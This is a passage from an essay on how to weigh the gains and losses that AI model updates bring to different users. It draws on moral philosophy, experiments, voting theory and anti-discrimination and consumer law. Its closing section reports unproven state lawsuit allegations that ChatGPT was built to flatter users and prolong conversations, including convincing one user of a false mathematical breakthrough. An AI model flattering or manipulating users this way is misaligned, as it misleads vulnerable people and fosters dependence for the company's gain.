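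T. M. Scanlon's contractualism explains more directly why a person with a grave loss has the stronger case. On this theory, an action is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) says that people may object to a principle because of how it would affect their own lives, but must also consider how the alternatives would affect others. Since each objection has to be one person's own, many people can't combine their small objections into a larger one.

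Scanlon's best-known example concerns Jones, who has had an accident in a television station's transmitter room during a World Cup match. Jones is getting extremely painful electric shocks, and his colleagues can free him only by interrupting the broadcast. Each viewer has some reason to object to missing part of the match, but no viewer's reason is nearly as strong as Jones's. His colleagues should therefore free him, however many people are watching.

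A chatbot company could face a similar choice. Suppose an update makes the model's tone slightly warmer, which is worth 0.001 points to each of 10 million users, but causes mental health crises that take ten other users from 20 points to 0. The gains total 10,000 points and the losses 200, so the satisfaction criterion allows the update. On Scanlon's view, nobody can justify one user's crisis by pointing to another user's slightly warmer replies, even if millions of users get them.

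The company might answer that Jones's colleagues know who is in pain, whereas it doesn't know which users will have a crisis. Before the update, each user has about a one-in-a-million chance of a crisis, which is an expected loss of 0.00002 points against an expected gain of 0.001. People accept a small risk of terrible harm when they cross a road, so perhaps every user could accept this one. But the company can be almost certain that somebody will have a crisis, and that person's loss is no smaller because the company couldn't identify them beforehand. Users are also unlikely to face equal risk. If all ten people who have a crisis came from a group of 1,000 users with a history of psychosis, each member of that group would have a 1% chance of a crisis, or an expected loss of 0.2 points. They would have good reason to reject the update even before knowing which of them it would harm.

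Strict one-by-one comparison is too strong in other cases. If one user would lose 5 points and a million would gain 4 each, it would forbid the change. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, looks for a middle position that fits two common judgments. Many people would save a large number from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death. They would also save one person from death rather than save any number of people from a very minor harm. In outline, following the account in *On Limited Aggregation*, his principle works like this:

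1. Everyone with something at stake has a claim. A claim is stronger the more the person would benefit, and the lower the level they would start from.
2. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side.
3. The right choice satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims.

Mann (2026), who defends a version of this view, writes that a claim to avoid a mild headache is so much weaker than a claim to avoid premature death that the first is irrelevant to the second.

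Suppose a gain is relevant only if it is at least a sixth of the largest loss, regardless of people's starting levels. When 100 users lose 5 points each and 900 gain 1 point each, each gain is a fifth of the largest loss, so the gains count and outweigh the losses by 900 points to 500. When the 100 users lose 8 or 12 points each, the gains are too small to count, and the rule forbids the change. It also forbids the nicer tone that comes with ten crises, but allows a change in which a million people gain 4 points each and one person loses 5.

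The choice of a sixth is arbitrary, and a gain just below the threshold is ignored while one just above it counts in full. Reducing a claim's weight gradually would soften this. Hart's *Limited Aggregation’s Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* sets out and tries to answer a harder problem, which the philosopher Joe Horton calls a "fatal dilemma". On some versions of the view, a change can pass at first and then fail after the case for it seems to have improved. For example, the change with the loss of 5 passed by 900 to 500. Suppose two more users would gain 8 points each and one more would lose 7. The extra gains are larger and more numerous than the extra loss. But each of the 900 small gains is now less than a sixth of the largest loss, so none of them counts. The remaining gains total 16 and the losses 507, so the rule forbids the change.

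Other versions avoid this result, but under them, two changes that each pass separately can fail when the company releases them together. This would be awkward for a company that bundles many changes into one update. Hart argues that the dilemma isn't fatal, and notes that under the main alternative, adding up every claim, enough fleeting itches can outweigh a grave harm to one person.

### Is the old model the right baseline?

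Comparing what each person has at stake doesn't by itself favour the old model. If 400 users would gain 5 points each and 600 would lose 1 each, the 400 have the strongest claims. If 100 users would gain 5 and another 100 would lose 5, their claims are equally strong. A user who objects specifically to being made worse off needs a reason why losing 5 points is worse than never getting them.

Scanlon's account of promises provides one argument for giving more weight to users who lose from a change. If a company assures users that it will keep a model available, and has good reason to believe that they want this assurance and may rely on it, it should normally keep the model unless they agree otherwise. People have strong reasons to want assurances they can count on, and a company that finds this obligation too burdensome can avoid it by not giving the assurance. Scanlon allows exceptions for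 people in serious need, so a company could withdraw a model that was reinforcing users' delusions even if it had promised another year of service.

Companies can also invite people to depend on a model without promising anything. Scanlon says we have good reason to object when others lead us to form expectations and then fail to fulfil them. A company that sells an AI companion with a name and a memory, and encourages people to talk to it every day, leads them to expect it will still be there next month. Those users have a stronger claim than people who grew attached to a model that its maker had always called experimental.

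But some users may owe their position under the old model to luck or to that model's mistakes. Parfit describes people with more manna than others because the wind blew it into their laps. He argues that this doesn't make the manna theirs and that sharing it out wouldn't injure them. He finds it hard to defend the assumption that the status quo is privileged, though he accepts that claims made under an existing agreement may have some force.

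Suppose a hospital's risk model underestimates the risk for one group of patients, so other patients get more than their share of the 100 places on an alert list. Correcting the model moves 15 places to the underestimated group. Fifteen people lose places they had under the old model, but an accurate ranking would have given those places to the patients who now receive them. The hospital never invited anyone to rely on its mistakes. The patients who drop off the list still have a claim to adequate care, but not to places they got through an error.

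The old model is therefore a reasonable baseline for measuring the losses of users whom the company led to rely on it, but not for measuring the loss of advantages that came from errors at other people's expense. Some users will have losses of both kinds. For example, a developer may have built a product in good faith on a model whose errors burdened other people. She has a claim to fair warning, but it would be wrong to keep the errors for her sake.

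### Vetoes and levelling down

Strong protection for losers can let a tiny group block a change that helps almost everyone. Suppose a change would move 999 users from 20 to 40 and one user from 20 to 19.9. Maximin forbids it, and so does a strict rule against making anyone worse off. This is a good reason to reject both as general rules, but not to reject every way of giving losers extra weight. The Nash product, one-by-one comparison and Voorhoeve's principle all allow the change.

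One-by-one comparison has a related problem, which is that it always seems to require whoever would lose less to accept the loss. Parfit thought Scanlon's theory had this implication. In his example, Grey could give an organ to White, which would shorten Grey's life by a few years but give White many more. Most people think Grey may keep his organ. Scanlon replies that we should compare what it would be like to live under each principle, not only what happens in one case. If people could demand an organ whenever they would benefit from it more than its owner, nobody could count on keeping their own, and White might soon have to give up the one he had received.

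Likewise, if any user could veto a model change that harmed her more than it helped any other single user, each user would sometimes be protected but would also miss out on many improvements. She might reasonably prefer a principle that permits small losses but forbids serious ones. This reply is weaker for a user who can expect to lose most of the time, like the southerners on Taurek's island.

The *levelling down* objection is an objection to the view that inequality is bad in itself. If that view is right, it is in one way better when well-off people lose what they have, even if nobody benefits. Parfit's example is blinding sighted people without helping anyone who is already blind, and many people find it impossible to believe that this would be better in any way. A speech-recognition company could likewise close the gap in accuracy between accents by making its transcripts worse for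 the speakers it serves best.

Egalitarians can answer that they also care about welfare, so they would oppose levelling down overall. Parfit (2012) thinks this misses the point, because their theory still implies that levelling down is better in one respect. *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* argues that egalitarians can resist the objection. They could reply that an outcome can be bad in some respect without being bad for anybody, as when a murderer lives happily ever after.

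A company can protect people who lose from a change without settling the dispute over levelling down, which means making some people worse off and nobody better off. The mean, the Nash product and the lowest level never rise when that happens, so none of them gives a reason to level down. Blocking a change to protect 100 users isn't levelling down, because those 100 users benefit.

### What people choose in experiments

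Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested Rawls's thought experiment on 2,508 people in five online studies. Each participant was in a group of four that harvested trees, and earned a bonus for each tree they got. The other three members were bots, though in most of the studies participants believed the bots were people. Some positions had many more trees than others. Participants chose whether an AI assistant should help the most disadvantaged members or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those who already had the most. Half of the choices were to be made behind the veil, where participants learned their position only after choosing. Participants in the control group knew their position beforehand.

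The table gives the odds of choosing to help the worst off behind the veil, relative to the odds in the control group.

| Study | People recruited | Version | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | Basic, larger sample | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | Live game with avatars | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
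| 5 | 235 | "Principle A" and "Principle B" in place of descriptions | No significant effect |

The two large studies are the best guide, and they suggest that the effect is real but much smaller than in the first study. The effect was not significant in the fifth study, which suggests that it may depend on how researchers describe the choice.

Participants then got a new position and said which principle they would choose for another round. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the worst off would now have earned more under the other principle. Among them, 66% of the veil group kept to their choice, compared with 30% of the control group. Among people who had chosen to maximise the harvest and would now have earned more by switching, only 29% of the veil group and 33% of the control group kept to their choice.

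In the first study, attitudes to risk explained 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil of ignorance, while mentions of fairness explained 51%. This is evidence against what Rawls's critics often suspect, that people behind the veil protect the worst off because they fear being among them. But participants gave their reasons after choosing, so some may have been justifying a choice they had made on other grounds.

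Other experiments have had different results. Weidinger and colleagues report that Frohlich and his co-authors found support for hybrid principles, which guarantee everyone a minimum and then maximise the total. They also cite "Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good", a 2019 paper by Huang, Greene and Bazerman. Participants in the tree-harvesting studies chose between only two principles and couldn't pick a hybrid, so those studies don't show that people want maximin.

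Moore and colleagues compared the Nash product with the sum. They asked Americans to imagine that a health department was considering three proposals that would help three equally large groups by different amounts, and to pick "the best compromise". In one scenario, a proposal would save two of the groups $101 per medical visit and the third group $1, while another would save every group $51. The first proposal has the higher sum (203 to 153), but the second has the higher product (132,651 to 10,201).

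When the product and the sum selected different proposals, participants who saw only the numbers chose the one with the highest product in 116 of 216 answers (54%) and the one with the highest sum in 37 (17%). With charts, participants chose the highest product in 67% to 76% of answers and the highest sum in 11% to 18%. Participants also preferred the product to maximin when those two rules selected different proposals. Without charts, however, they chose the proposal that was best by both product and sum only 42% of the time, when guessing would give 33%, so many of them probably found the numbers hard to follow.

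The word "compromise" may also have led people to favour options that gave every group something. Because the groups were always the same size, the experiment didn't test whether people would put a small minority ahead of a large majority. None of its proposals took anything away, and in the other experiment the AI assistant only ever added trees, so both experiments are about how to share out a benefit. To test the case of the 900 and the 100, researchers would have to ask people to approve a loss, and vary whether the losers started at 20 or at 40.

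## Repeated updates and groups that keep losing

Companies update their models repeatedly, and a user who loses from one update may gain from the next four. So perhaps a company should only have to justify the whole series of updates, not each one by itself.

### Losses that even out

John Hicks made this argument in 1941 for reforms that pass the Kaldor-Hicks test, where the winners gain enough to compensate the losers but need not pay them. Liscow, in *Is Efficiency Biased?*, quotes his prediction that if a society adopted every such reform, almost everyone would probably be better off eventually. The economist Deirdre McCloskey gives the argument a Rawlsian form. According to *Harming Irreparably*, she asks whether you would rather be born into a society that forbids every innovation that harms anyone and stays at $3 a day, or one that allows innovation and reaches $137 a day.

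Suppose each update gives 90% of users 1 point and takes 5 points from the other 10%, who are chosen at random each time. After *n* updates, a user who has lost *k* times has a net gain of *n* − 6*k* points. After 20 updates, about 13% of users are behind, having lost at least four times. After 100 updates, only about 2% are behind, having lost at least 17 times.

The table also shows what happens with the larger losses from the running example, and when the same people lose every time.

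| Each update | Users behind after 20 updates (new losers each time) | Users behind after 100 updates (new losers each time) | Loss per loser after 20 updates (same losers each time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% gain 1, 10% lose 5 | 13% | 2% | 100 points |
| 90% gain 1, 10% lose 8 | 32% | 30% | 160 points |
| 90% gain 1, 10% lose 12 | 61% | 79% | 240 points |

In the second row, the average gain is only 0.1 points per update, so even after 100 updates, luck matters more than the total gain. In the third row, the average user loses, and more updates leave more people worse off.

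Even in the first row, the long run may be too long to wait for. OpenAI updated GPT-4o about five times a year, and at that rate 100 updates would take 20 years. An Econlib (2009) post also objects to economists who promise that efficient policies will make everyone better off, because some of the world's billions of people have very unusual preferences. Economists can make the weaker claim that everyone can *expect* to gain. Hicks promised only that almost everyone would gain, which is consistent with the 2%.

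The argument also works only if each loss is small enough for later gains to make up for it. The economist A. Mitchell Polinsky, whom *Harming Irreparably* cites, assumed that no loss, or run of losses, would "bankrupt" a person and keep them from sharing in later gains. Model changes can break this assumption. A patient who dies because a hospital's new risk model ranked her too low can't benefit from the next 99 updates. *Harming Irreparably* adds that a gain of another kind can't make up for some losses, such as the loss of a community or of self-respect.

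### Majority rule over many votes

The political scientist Douglas Rae made a similar case for majority rule. He considered someone joining a group that will vote on many questions, who doesn't know what the questions will be or which side they will take. Rae concluded that if this person wants the outcome they voted for as often as possible, they should choose simple majority rule. Michael Taylor proved this in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule* (1969).

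On each question, majority rule gives the larger side its way, so it satisfies as many people as possible. If everyone is equally likely to be on either side, each person's chance of being satisfied equals the average share of people satisfied, so majority rule maximizes that chance too. Suppose five people each have a 50% chance of favouring any proposal. Each of them gets the outcome they want 69% of the time under majority rule, 63% of the time if a proposal needs four votes, and 53% of the time if it needs all five.

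But this counts how often users win and ignores how much they gain or lose. In the third row of the table, a majority approves every update and each user is on the winning side 90% of the time, yet after 100 updates, 79% of users are worse off than when they started.

### When the same people lose each time

Both arguments depend on different people losing from one change to the next. If the same 10% lose 5 points every time, each of them has lost 100 points after 20 updates, while everyone else has gained 20. The people in the losing group started at 20, so they reach zero after the fourth update. The average gain is still 0.4 points per update and every vote is still 900 to 100, just as when chance picks the losers, so a company that looks at each update separately can't tell the two situations apart.

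The losers also don't have to be exactly the same people every time. If a user gains 1 point or loses 5 from each update, she can expect to fall behind if her chance of losing is more than one in six. Suppose a tenth of users each have a 30% chance of losing from any update. They gain from most updates but lose 0.8 points per update on average, or 16 points after 20 updates.

Liscow explains how a decision rule can make the same group lose repeatedly. Suppose a park costs $1 million, and a rich neighbourhood would pay $2 million for one while a poor neighbourhood would pay $500,000. Even if both would enjoy a park equally, a city that follows the Kaldor-Hicks test builds it in the rich neighbourhood, and does the same with the next park. Liscow thinks losses may even out under policies that don't systematically favour either group, but not under policies like this one. A company that launches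 whichever model earns the most revenue is similarly biased towards users who spend more.

Democratic theorists call a group that always loses votes a *persistent minority*. Christiano distinguishes this from majority tyranny, because a majority can outvote a minority every time while sincerely trying to treat it well. The usual reason for accepting defeat is that you had an equal say and may win next time. The objection is that this reason means little to someone who can predict that her vote, though equal, will never change the result.

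A defender of majority rule can reply that permanent blocs are unusual. *Complexities of Majority Voting* points out that voting on several issues usually produces several different majorities and minorities, which may make majority rule less of a problem. For example, a user with a rare accent might lose from a change to speech recognition but gain from one that improves answers about tax.

This reply works better for a chatbot with many uses than for a model with one task, because with only one task, the trait that caused the first loss is likely to matter again. When Kolluri and colleagues slightly compressed a transcription model, the only group that clearly lost already had the highest error rate. That result gives a company a reason to check for repeated losses, but it comes from one experiment rather than a series of updates, so it doesn't show how common such losses are.

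### How losing feeds on itself

A group can also lose repeatedly because its earlier losses drove some of its members away. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, set out an early mathematical model of this process. In each round, users try the current model, some of them leave, new users arrive, and the company retrains on data from whoever is there. For each group *k*:

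users next round = *N*ₖ × *s*(*L*ₖ) + *b*ₖ

Here *N*ₖ is the group's current number of users, *L*ₖ is its average loss (how badly the model serves it), *s* is the share of users who stay, and *b*ₖ is the number of new users. The share who stay falls as the loss rises. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all users, so a group that shrinks has less influence on the next model.

In one of their examples, a model has a single setting. One group wants it at −1 and the other at +1, and a user's loss is the squared distance from the setting she wants. If the groups are the same size, training sets it to 0, everyone has a loss of 1, and 37% of users stay each round. If the first group then becomes slightly larger by chance, the setting moves a little towards −1, more of the second group leave, and the next setting is closer still to −1. The imbalance grows by about 10% a round at first.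 Eventually the setting reaches −1, although nobody chose to favour either group. The second group's loss is then 4, and only 2% of its users stay each round.

The researchers' remedy is *distributionally robust optimisation*, which concentrates on the users the model serves worst. It minimises the average of:

max(0, loss − η)²

The robust method ignores any training example with a loss below a threshold η and squares the excess above it, which gives large losses extra weight. The company doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. In a simulated classification task, ordinary training served two groups equally well at first, but in most runs one group's accuracy fell sharply after about 300 rounds. With the robust method, accuracy stayed at about 80%.

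Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the idea on an autocomplete keyboard. They trained ten simple word-prediction models on tweets, five with each method, varying the share of tweets in African-American English from 10% to 90%. A thousand online workers each used one of the models to retype ten tweets written in either African-American or Standard American English. The workers then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the system.

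The researchers used these answers to simulate many rounds of people leaving and the company retraining. The robust method raised median satisfaction for the African-American English group from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share who would stay from 70% to 85%, with only slight falls for the other group. But no one left a service, and the researchers assigned each worker a dialect to type, so the experiment is better evidence of how the models handled the tweets than of how real speakers would behave.

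The robust method can treat noisy or malicious data as a badly served minority, because both produce large losses. Hashimoto and colleagues also consider it unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans and admissions, where the groups it protects may not be those that have suffered discrimination.

Departures can distort a company's decisions even if the company never retrains on user data. The change in the running example raises satisfaction by 1 point for 900 users and lowers it by 12 for the other 100, so it fails the satisfaction criterion. If an earlier update had already driven away half of those 100, the same change would raise the mean among the remaining 950 users by about 0.3 points, and the company could make it. To avoid this, the company has to keep counting people who left because of earlier updates.

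### Small approved losses that add up

A company can also harm a group gradually through updates that each pass a careful test. Suppose it uses a non-inferiority margin of 5 percentage points. If each update lowers a group's satisfaction by 3 points and the sample is large enough, every update passes. After five updates, satisfaction has fallen from 70% to 55%.

Medical statisticians call this gradual decline *bio-creep*. Both generous margins and errors in the tests can cause it. If a test wrongly approves 5% of harmful updates and a manufacturer submits 20 harmful updates, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets through. The approved update then becomes the version that the next one has to match.

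*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated this for medical algorithms that change after approval. Bio-creep occurred regularly under simple approval policies that didn't limit the overall rate of errors. Two policies that did limit it kept bio-creep under control and still approved most of the beneficial changes they would have approved without the limit. But *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that such guarantees hold only if the data come from the same distribution throughout, so a hospital whose patients or treatments change over the years can't rely on them.

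A company can avoid much of the problem with margins by comparing each update with the original model as well as the latest one, as the FDA asked manufacturers to do in 2024. In the example, the second update would fail, because satisfaction would be 6 points below where it started. But the original is a poor standard once a group's satisfaction has risen. If it had gone from 70% to 85%, a series of updates could erase the gain through small losses, and each would still pass. The company could prevent this by also comparing each update with the version that had served the group best, though it would need enough data to know that this version's test result wasn't due to chance.

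### Voting rules with a memory

Another way to protect a persistent minority is to give people more influence after they lose. Lackner (2020) studied such rules as *perpetual voting*. One of his aims was for every voter to approve of at least one decision within any period of a certain length. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, look for guarantees that grow with a group's size. If 51% of voters always agree, they get every decision under ordinary voting, but would get only about 51% of decisions under a proportional rule.

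One such rule, *Sequential Phragmén*, keeps a "load" for each voter. Every decision adds a total load of 1, which the rule divides among the voters who approve of the outcome. The rule chooses the option that keeps the highest resulting load as low as possible, so voters who have rarely got their way have priority.

Suppose 900 users always want one kind of update, 100 always want another, and ties go to the larger group. Each win for the 900 adds 1/900 to each of their loads, and each win for the 100 adds 1/100 to each of theirs. The 900 win the first nine decisions, which brings each of their loads to 1/100. A tenth win in a row would raise it to 10/900, which is more than the 1/100 that each of the 100 would have after a win, so the 100 win the tenth decision. The pattern then repeats, and the 100 win one decision in ten.

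How much this helps depends on what the vote is about. If the only choice each time is whether to release an update that leaves the 100 users 5 points worse off, their single win spares them one loss in ten, so they end up 45 points down instead of 50. To do better than that, they need a vote between different updates, including one that would help them a lot. Chandak and colleagues suggest extending the rules to weight issues by importance, since some issues may matter more to certain minorities.

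Sequential Phragmén also guarantees only that at least one member of the group will approve of each decision in the group's share, and this may be a different member each time. A group whose members agree on only some of the questions gets a proportionally smaller guarantee.

Chandak and colleagues tested several rules on the Moral Machine data about whom a self-driving car should spare. For each of 197 countries, they trained a model to predict people's preferences, then had each model vote for one of 100 options in each of 100 rounds. They compared the results with those of a single model trained on an equal number of answers from each country.

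The single model chose the same option as ordinary voting in 84% of rounds. Although it was trained on everybody's answers, it mostly sided with the most popular view instead of blending them. The proportional rules spread approval much more evenly, and countries near the bottom got their way more often. However, the researchers had deliberately generated options on which countries disagreed, because random options usually produced very similar votes. The voters were also models of whole countries, so the experiment provides no evidence about minorities within them.

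Proportional rules needn't lower average satisfaction much. Chandak and colleagues also applied them to ballots from recent elections in California and Colorado. One rule gave voters almost the same average satisfaction as ordinary voting and distributed it more equally, but it requires the votes on all decisions before any decision is made. A company can't collect those votes for updates it hasn't built yet.

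Every proportional rule also gives some people a reason to lie. Under Sequential Phragmén, a user who expects a popular update to pass anyway can pretend to oppose it, which keeps her load low for the next vote. The order of decisions also affects the results, so a company could schedule a trivial question for the round when the minority is due to win.

To use such a rule, a developer would have to keep records that ordinary A/B tests don't produce. For each update, it would need to know which options each user or group preferred, which option it chose, and how much each user or group had got their way before. To weight decisions by importance, it would also need to know the size of each gain or loss. Pooled, anonymous ratings don't contain this information. Recording totals for groups would intrude less on privacy than keeping each person's history, but would miss any group the developer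 hadn't thought to track.

The developer would also need a policy for users who join or leave, because Chandak and colleagues assume that the voters stay the same. If new users started with a load of zero, they would have priority over people who had been losing for years, and anyone could get that priority by opening a new account. Starting newcomers at the average load would avoid this.

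## What the law lets customer preference justify

Several laws limit how far a company can harm some people because others would like the result, though no law requires it to let users vote on a new model. Courts have set the clearest limits in hiring cases.

### Passengers who preferred stewardesses

Celio Diaz applied to be a flight attendant with Pan American World Airways in 1967. Pan Am rejected him because it hired only women for the job. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans sex discrimination in hiring, but an employer can insist on one sex if that is "reasonably necessary to the normal operation" of the business.

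Pan Am won at trial with arguments that closely resemble the majority and satisfaction criteria. According to the Fifth Circuit's ruling on appeal, *Diaz v. Pan American World Airways, Inc* (1971), the trial court found that passengers overwhelmingly preferred female flight attendants and that hiring only women would produce "better average performance" at tasks such as reassuring anxious flyers. Some men would be good at these tasks, but Pan Am had no practical way to identify them, so hiring men would lower the average.

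The appeals court ruled for Diaz without disputing these findings. The judges held that because Title VII uses the word "necessary", convenience isn't enough. An airline can exclude men only if employing them would undermine the essence of its business, which is carrying passengers safely. A soothing manner was peripheral to that, and Pan Am already had 283 male stewards on some of its foreign flights. The company could still judge each applicant on how well he reassured people, but it couldn't reject all men just because most might do it badly.

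The judges added that Congress had passed the Act largely to overcome prejudices like those of the passengers. Customer preference could count only if it arose from the company's inability to provide its primary service. The Supreme Court declined to review the case and later quoted the Fifth Circuit's test in *Dothard v. Rawlinson*.

### A client who objected to a headscarf

Asma Bougnaoui was a design engineer at Micropole, a French IT consultancy. A client complained that her Islamic headscarf had upset some of its staff and asked for "no veil next time". When she refused to take it off for clients, Micropole dismissed her. Two Paris courts accepted the company's reasons. France's Court of Cassation then asked the EU's top court whether the client's wish could count as a "genuine and determining occupational requirement", which would make the dismissal lawful.

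The European Court of Justice held in *Bougnaoui and ADDH* (2017) that an employer's willingness to please a customer does not create a genuine occupational requirement. The nature or context of the job must objectively dictate one.

On the same day, the court decided a similar case, *Achbita*, in which the company had banned all employees from wearing visible political, philosophical or religious signs. Von Ungern's *Case Comment* explains that the court held that this was not direct discrimination and that a wish to appear neutral to customers could justify the ban. A company therefore can't single out one employee because a client objects to her religion, but it may be able to adopt a general rule with its customers in mind. These two actions differ less than they seem to if the customers want neutrality only because they dislike headscarves.

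### From hiring to the design of a service

Both rulings apply employment law, so they don't directly govern a company's choice of model for its users. The preferences in those cases were also partly external, because the passengers and the client had views about who should serve them. Most users who prefer a new speech-recognition model just want better transcripts, and that preference involves no prejudice for a court to correct.

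The reasoning in *Diaz* applies best when a company sorts its users by a protected trait, such as sex or race. Suppose a bank's chatbot gives women shorter answers about investing because most women in an A/B test rated short answers higher. Average satisfaction rises, but a woman who wants the details gets worse service because of what other women like. Under *Diaz*'s reasoning, the bank could ask each customer how much detail she wants, but it couldn't infer the answer from her sex.

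Most model changes don't sort users at all. The company gives everyone the same model, which happens to work worse for some of them.

### When the same practice harms one group more

In EU and British law, a practice that applies to everyone but puts a protected group at a disadvantage can be *indirect discrimination*. The US equivalent is *disparate impact*. Neither requires intent to discriminate.

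The directive that the European Court of Justice applied in *Bougnaoui* covers only employment. Other EU directives have similar rules for goods and services, but only for race, ethnic origin and sex. Britain's Equality Act 2010 covers most services and a longer list of traits. The analysis has four steps:

1. *A neutral practice:* the company applies the same rule or system to everyone.
2. *A disadvantaged group:* the practice puts people who share a protected trait at a particular disadvantage compared with others.
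3. *A legitimate aim:* the company has a good reason for the practice.
4. *A less harmful alternative:* the practice is unlawful if the company could reasonably achieve the same aim with less harm to the group.

The burden of proof at the fourth step differs between jurisdictions. In EU and British law, the company has to justify its practice, which in the EU means showing that it is appropriate and necessary. In the United States, the details vary between fields, but according to Harvard Law School, a complainant usually needs extensive statistics to show that a particular policy caused significant harm to the group. If the policy's goals are legitimate, the complainant must also show that a less discriminatory alternative would achieve them.

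### An update that fails speakers of one dialect

Suppose a company updates a speech-recognition model that has 1,000 users, 100 of whom speak a particular dialect:

| Users | Words right before | Words right after |
|---|---|---|
| 900 other users | 90% | 93% |
| 100 dialect speakers | 85% | 79% |
| Average | 89.5% | 91.6% |

The first step is easy to meet because everyone gets the same model. The second is harder because dialect is not itself a protected trait, so a dialect speaker would have to show that the harm falls on a protected group, such as people of one ethnic origin.

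Averaging accuracy across the whole ethnic group can understate the dialect speakers' loss. If half of the users from that group speak the dialect, the group's average accuracy falls from 87.5% to 86%, while the dialect speakers' accuracy falls by 6 points. If only a third speak it, the group's average stays at 88.3%.

The group may still have a case, because the law compares its members with other people, not with their own past. In the last example, the model's accuracy for the group hasn't changed, but the gap with everyone else has grown from 1.7 to 4.7 points. Conversely, if accuracy for the dialect speakers had fallen from 97% to 93%, they would be worse off but have no claim, because the model would now serve them as well as anyone. The rule against indirect discrimination therefore addresses unequal treatment, and only sometimes protects people from a loss.

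At the third step, greater accuracy is clearly a legitimate aim. The company can use user satisfaction and majority preference as evidence that the update meets a real need.

They help much less at the fourth step, because the company must also consider other ways of meeting that need. If it could keep the old model running for dialect speakers or train the new one on more recordings of their speech, it would struggle to show that giving everyone the same new model was necessary. It might reply that two models cost too much to run. In the United States, the dialect speaker would have to propose the alternative and show that it worked, although the company has most of the test results.

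A small loss, such as the 0.9-point rise in errors that Kolluri and colleagues found for Black speakers, might not be significant enough to pass the second step.

### The US government's retreat from disparate impact

On 23 April 2025, President Trump issued an executive order telling federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. On 10 December, the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. Harvard Law School notes that the department did this without public consultation, and that it will still use data on unequal outcomes as evidence of intentional discrimination.

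The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) followed on 11 June, ending disparate-impact liability under its own Title VI rules to reduce compliance costs and to match what it considers the law's original meaning. The departments of the Interior, Commerce and Agriculture made similar changes. According to LeadingAge's *HHS eliminates disparate impact provisions from Title VI regulations*, the health department did the same on 24 July. So the department can no longer use Title VI against a hospital's risk model merely because the model works worse for one ethnic group.

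Patients can't enforce the Title VI rules themselves either. The Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that only the government can, according to the National Law Review. Once an agency repeals its rules, nobody can bring a disparate-impact claim under them.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has made the same change for lending, as Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* reports. But federal agencies can't repeal statutes. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so workers can still sue over a hiring model. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* also lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey among the states with strict rules of their own.

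Even before 2025, these federal rules rarely applied to ordinary chatbots, because they mainly covered employment, housing, credit and federally funded programmes. The changes matter more for hospitals, banks and public agencies that use models to make decisions about people.

### The right to leave after a harmful change

European consumers have another protection, which doesn't depend on belonging to any group. Article 19 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019) governs changes to digital services that a trader supplies over a period of time. The European Union has applied it since 1 January 2022. If a change goes beyond what is needed to keep the service in line with the contract, the trader must meet three conditions:

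- The contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it.
- The consumer pays nothing extra.
- The trader tells the consumer about the change clearly.

If the change does more than minor harm to a consumer's access to the service or use of it, the trader must also tell the consumer what will change and when. It must do so reasonably far in advance and in a form the consumer can keep, such as an email. The consumer can then end the contract free of charge within 30 days of receiving the notice or of the change, whichever is later. The consumer does not have this right if the trader lets them keep the old version at no extra cost and that version still meets the contract.

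If all the users in the first row of the running example are EU consumers and a loss of 5 points is more than minor, each of the 100 losers can end the contract, even though 900 users gain. The company might give "a better service for most users" as its valid reason for the change, but that wouldn't remove this right. The 100 don't need to share an ethnic origin or any other trait to have it.

However, the right to leave under Article 19 mainly helps people who have paid for a year, since monthly subscribers can usually cancel anyway. It also doesn't give users the old model back, which is what many of them want. ECC Finland's *Digital content and services* notes that the directive leaves compensation for harm to national law.

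Courts may also disagree about which harms are more than minor. A blind user whose screen reader stops working with a chatbot has a strong case. A user who finds the new model colder can still do everything she did before, so she would have to persuade a court that the old model's warmth was part of the service.

### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

Several US states have accused OpenAI of designing ChatGPT in ways that keep users engaged and harm some of them. Florida sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, and eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. None of these allegations has been proved in court.

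The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) calls sycophancy a design feature. It alleges that OpenAI built ChatGPT to affirm what users say and prolong conversations, because longer conversations produce more training data and sell more expensive subscriptions. The complaint gives the example of Allan Brooks, who had not finished high school. ChatGPT allegedly convinced him that he was making a mathematical breakthrough and told him he needed a paid subscription to work it out. In Brooks's own case, Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) alleges that OpenAI knew its design would cause "some users to suffer depression and psychosis" and released it without a warning.

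The eight states are Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) write in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. The states also cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users and made them dependent. They separately accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent.

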